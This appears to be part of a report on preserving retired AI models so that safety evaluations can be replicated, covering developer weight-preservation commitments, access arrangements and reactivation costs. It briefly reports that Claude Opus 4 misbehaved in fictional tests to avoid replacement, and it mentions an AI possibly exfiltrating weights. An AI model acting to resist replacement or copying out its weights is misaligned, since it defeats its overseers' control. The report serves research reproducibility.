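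A hosted chatbot has more parts to preserve. Its safety filters may be models with weights of their own, and its old software may not run on new chips. Reuel and colleagues note that developers may have to maintain compatible hardware and software to offer discontinued systems on request. Some parts are outside the developer's control. If the chatbot searched the web during the study, the same search a year later will probably return different pages, so the evaluators need to save the original pages.

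A model can return under its old name without its old configuration, as happened with GPT-4o. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying users within days. According to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), users noticed in late September that a different model was answering some emotional or sensitive messages when they had selected GPT-4o. OpenAI's head of ChatGPT described this as a safety measure. An evaluator who had tested GPT-4o's responses to distressed users in July could not have relied on ChatGPT to repeat the test in October, even if GPT-4o's weights were the same.

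### Anthropic's promise to keep weights

On 4 November 2025, in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models, and of any models it uses significantly inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It gave four reasons. Retiring a model restricts research on it and takes it away from users who value it. The third reason was safety, because in fictional test scenarios Claude Opus 4 had misbehaved to avoid replacement when it had no other option. The fourth, which Anthropic called the most speculative, was that models might have morally relevant preferences about being replaced.

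Anthropic did not promise to keep the models running. It said it has to retire old models to make room for new ones because the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available grow roughly in proportion to the number it serves. It described preserving the weights as a small and cheap first step.

Anthropic's promise doesn't mention the filters, prompts or serving software, and it probably doesn't cover early checkpoints, such as those Apollo Research received before the launch of Claude Opus 4.6. The company could delete a checkpoint without breaking the promise unless it had released that version or used it significantly itself.

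Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights also lasts only as long as the company exists. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, thezvi suggests that Anthropic commit to having someone else take over the weights if it closes.

*On model weight preservation*, a blog post by haggstrom, argues that Anthropic has promised too much by committing to keep its models' weights. The company might discover, after a model has been in use for months, that the model can help people build biological weapons. It might then have to delete the weights, because someone could steal them or an AI system could copy them out. This is a good argument for an exception to the promise, but a weaker one against making it. Deletion would also prevent other evaluators from checking the discovery, which they would have good reason to do. A reader of the post proposed a sensible compromise, in which safety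 researchers could study the model in an offline, high-security facility until a fixed deletion date.

### Claude Opus 3 after retirement

Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but did not withdraw it completely. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, all paying users of its chat service can still select the model. Anyone else who would find it valuable can apply for API access, which Anthropic intends to grant "liberally". The company kept Opus 3 available because many users were fond of it and researchers found it interesting to study.

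An evaluator who wants to repeat an old study that used the API should apply for API access, since the chat service may add its own system prompt. Anthropic has not published criteria for approving applications or said how long the arrangement will last.

Anthropic also said it was not committing to do the same for every model. It has since retired seven more, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, and has announced no exception for any of them. It acknowledges that researchers lose access to models they need for comparative studies, and hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point. For now, a team that wants to repeat a study of Sonnet 4.5 has no regular way to use the model, although its weights still exist.

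### What OpenAI, Google and xAI offer

OpenAI does not appear to have promised to keep the weights of retired models. It does say developers may "in some cases" be able to buy dedicated capacity and continue using a model after its shutdown date. They have to ask the sales team, and OpenAI doesn't publish the price or say which models qualify. This could work for a well-funded replication, but OpenAI could refuse an evaluator whose findings it disliked.

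In July 2026, admirers of GPT-4o, in a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group, called on OpenAI to publish the weights of the model's March 2025 version, or at least to promise not to delete them. 量子位 reported in October that OpenAI had not responded.

Google says it permanently deactivates retired models on its cloud service. It doesn't explain whether this includes deleting the weights, and it seems to have made no public promise to keep them. In *Proposal*, a post on Google's developer forum, an independent developer asked the company to release Gemini 2.5 under a licence for research and preservation. Google doesn't seem to have replied.

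xAI has published some of its older weights. Damore (2026), in *Open Source GPT-4o Petition*, cites the release of Grok-1, with 314 billion weights, in March 2024 and Grok-2.5 in August 2025. These releases preserve two models but don't commit xAI to publishing others. OpenAI has also published weights, but Fortune (2025) describes its August 2025 release as a new model, so it did nothing for studies of the company's retired ones.

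### Five ways to keep a version available

| Arrangement | Cost | Security exposure | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended public service | Chips all year, plus upkeep | Always online, with its old weaknesses open to any customer | The developer |
| Access by request | Upkeep, and chips that are either reserved or slow to start | Approved users only, but possibly online all year | The developer, for each applicant |
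| Periodic reactivation | Upkeep, and chips for a few weeks | Approved users only, and offline for most of the year | The developer, unless a contract sets the terms |
| Release of old weights | Little for the developer; users pay to run the model | Permanent, because nobody can recall the copies | The developer once, then anyone with a copy |
| Deposit with an independent archive | Storage and security, plus upkeep and chips if the archive runs the model | One more organization to attack | The archive, under terms agreed with the developer |

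Keeping a model in public service for longer is the most convenient option for researchers, but it also keeps the model available to people it might harm. Tech Justice Law Project, which is suing OpenAI, alleges in its *TJLP Statement on OpenAI Retiring Dangerous ChatGPT 4o Model* (2026) that GPT-4o harmed scores of people, including by encouraging suicide. The lawsuits are also a reason to keep an offline copy, since an expert witness may need to test the version the users had.

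A developer that releases old weights lets anyone repeat a study without permission. As OpenAI prepared its open model, its researcher Aidan Clark said, "This one can't be deprecated," according to The Decoder (2025). For the same reason, the developer can't undo a release that turns out to be a mistake. CFG's *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* warns that people can remove the safeguards from open weights with minimal effort, and that thousands of such models already circulate. Old weights can also contain trade secrets that are still relevant to the newest models.

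The coalition wants OpenAI to release the March 2025 version of GPT-4o. It argues that this is safe because the company's August 2024 safety report rated the model's risks in cybersecurity, biology and autonomy as low. But in the persuasion experiment described earlier, the March 2025 version changed people's opinions more than the August 2024 version did. The old ratings may still be right, but someone would have to test the March version to confirm them.

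An independent archive would protect a version if the developer closed or lost interest. The developer could encrypt the weights and divide the key among itself, the archive and a government institute, so that any two of them could open the file. No developer of a closed model appears to have tried this. A developer may not want the other two to be able to open the file without its consent, but if they couldn't, the key could be lost if the company closed. The archive would also need the serving software and suitable chips to repeat any tests.

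For most evaluations of closed models, periodic reactivation is the best compromise. A second team can use the original system for long enough to repeat the work, and the weights stay offline for the rest of the year.

### What a two-week reactivation costs

thezvi divides the cost of an old model into the work of keeping it compatible with the developer's systems and the cost of running it when someone makes a request. If F is the fixed cost per year, h the cost of the chips per week and w the number of weeks the model runs, the yearly cost is

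C = F + w × h

With the earlier example of 32 chips at $3 an hour each, h is about $16,100. The chips cost about $839,000 for 52 weeks and $32,000 for two. The saving then depends on F:

| Fixed cost per year | Total for continuous service | Total for two weeks | Continuous service costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $839,000 | $32,000 | 26 times as much |
| $100,000 | $939,000 | $132,000 | 7 times as much |
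| $1 million | $1.84 million | $1.03 million | 1.8 times as much |

Storage is a very small part of the fixed cost, F. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes two terabytes, and ordinary cloud storage for one copy costs roughly $500 a year. Most of F is for engineers who keep the old software working, test it on new chips and repair security holes. The developer also has to guard the files and decide who may use the model. If this work costs a million dollars a year, a short reactivation saves less than half of the total. Developers don't appear to publish the figure, and thezvi admits not knowing how much this part of the cost matters.

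A fixed date also makes researchers wait. If a model runs for one fortnight a year, a team that becomes ready at a random time waits about 24 weeks on average. Splitting the fortnight into two separate weeks cuts the average to 12 weeks at the same chip cost, but engineers have to set up the model twice. Under the model version clause, evaluators can instead request a reactivation with ten business days' notice.

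At the start of each reactivation, the developer should compare the hash of the weights with the original hash, and the evaluator should rerun the control set from the first study. If the scores fall outside the range of the original repeated runs, something in the restored configuration is probably different. Yearly reactivation also lets the developer find damaged files or missing software while the engineers who know the system still work there.

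### Open weights as a fixed copy

Evaluators who download an open-weight model's weights in time don't need the developer to preserve anything. Michaelov and colleagues say that a known version that researchers run themselves is fixed by definition. They add that the publisher can still update or withdraw the files, so researchers should record where and when they downloaded them and, if possible, store a copy that the licence allows them to share. Wolfrath and colleagues recommend archiving the weights alongside the paper.

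The copy needs a hash for every part. *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (2026) records hashes for the models it tested, but one Mistral model came in several parts and the recorded hash covers only one of them. The study's archive rightly discloses this, but a later researcher can't use that hash to tell whether the other parts have changed.

A stored copy protects a study when hosts withdraw a model, as happened to ten of the fifteen models in Sarkar's self-audit. The copy doesn't guarantee the same results, because compression, hardware and software versions all affect a model's answers. The evaluator should store the software with the weights and record the type of chip. A second team still has to pay for enough chips to run the model, which may be expensive if the model is large.

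### What saved outputs can replace

An evaluator who can't keep the model can still keep the requests, the full answers, the records of any actions the model took and the scoring code. Other researchers can use these to answer many later questions:

| Later question | Are the saved files enough? |
|---|---|
| Did the scoring code make mistakes? | Yes |
| Would a stricter definition of refusal change the result? | Yes |
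| How much did the answers vary between runs? | Yes, if the evaluator saved every run |
| Does a newer model do better on the same requests? | Yes, because only the newer model has to run |
| Would the old model have refused a reworded request? | No |
| Does a newly discovered jailbreak work on the old model? | No |
| Did a hidden filter cause the refusals? | Usually not |

The 2023 dispute about GPT-4 included both kinds of question. Anyone with the saved answers could remove the formatting marks from the June snapshot's programs and check whether the code worked. But the critics' test with composite numbers needed new answers from the snapshots. OpenAI's shutdown dates for both GPT-4 snapshots have passed, so outsiders could not run such a test today.

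*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) published all 12,000 answers it collected from four models, along with its measurement scripts. One of the four was a GPT-4o snapshot that OpenAI will retire on 14 January 2027. After that date, other researchers can still measure the published answers in new ways, but they won't be able to collect new ones from the snapshot.

The published files need to be complete. The code for *Same Quantity, Different Answer* can regenerate some of the analyses from saved records without running any model, but it needs the full transcripts to repeat the original scoring or redraw the figures. Those transcripts exceeded the archive's size limit, so readers have to request them from the author. Putting them in a public repository that accepts large files would be safer than relying on one person to supply them years later.

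Evaluators can also collect model outputs for future studies that nobody has planned yet. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) presents large collections of English and Czech text written by language models. The team generally doesn't sample open models, because it can store the weights and generate the text later, but it samples closed models while they are still available. It was too late to sample the original GPT-3 model from 2020, which the paper describes as "probably lost forever".

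A retirement notice is therefore a good reason to collect more data. The phishing group, for example, could reword each of its 400 requests in five ways and send each rewording five times. Later researchers could use the 10,000 additional answers to find out whether small changes in wording affected the refusal rate, even if the group had never considered that question.
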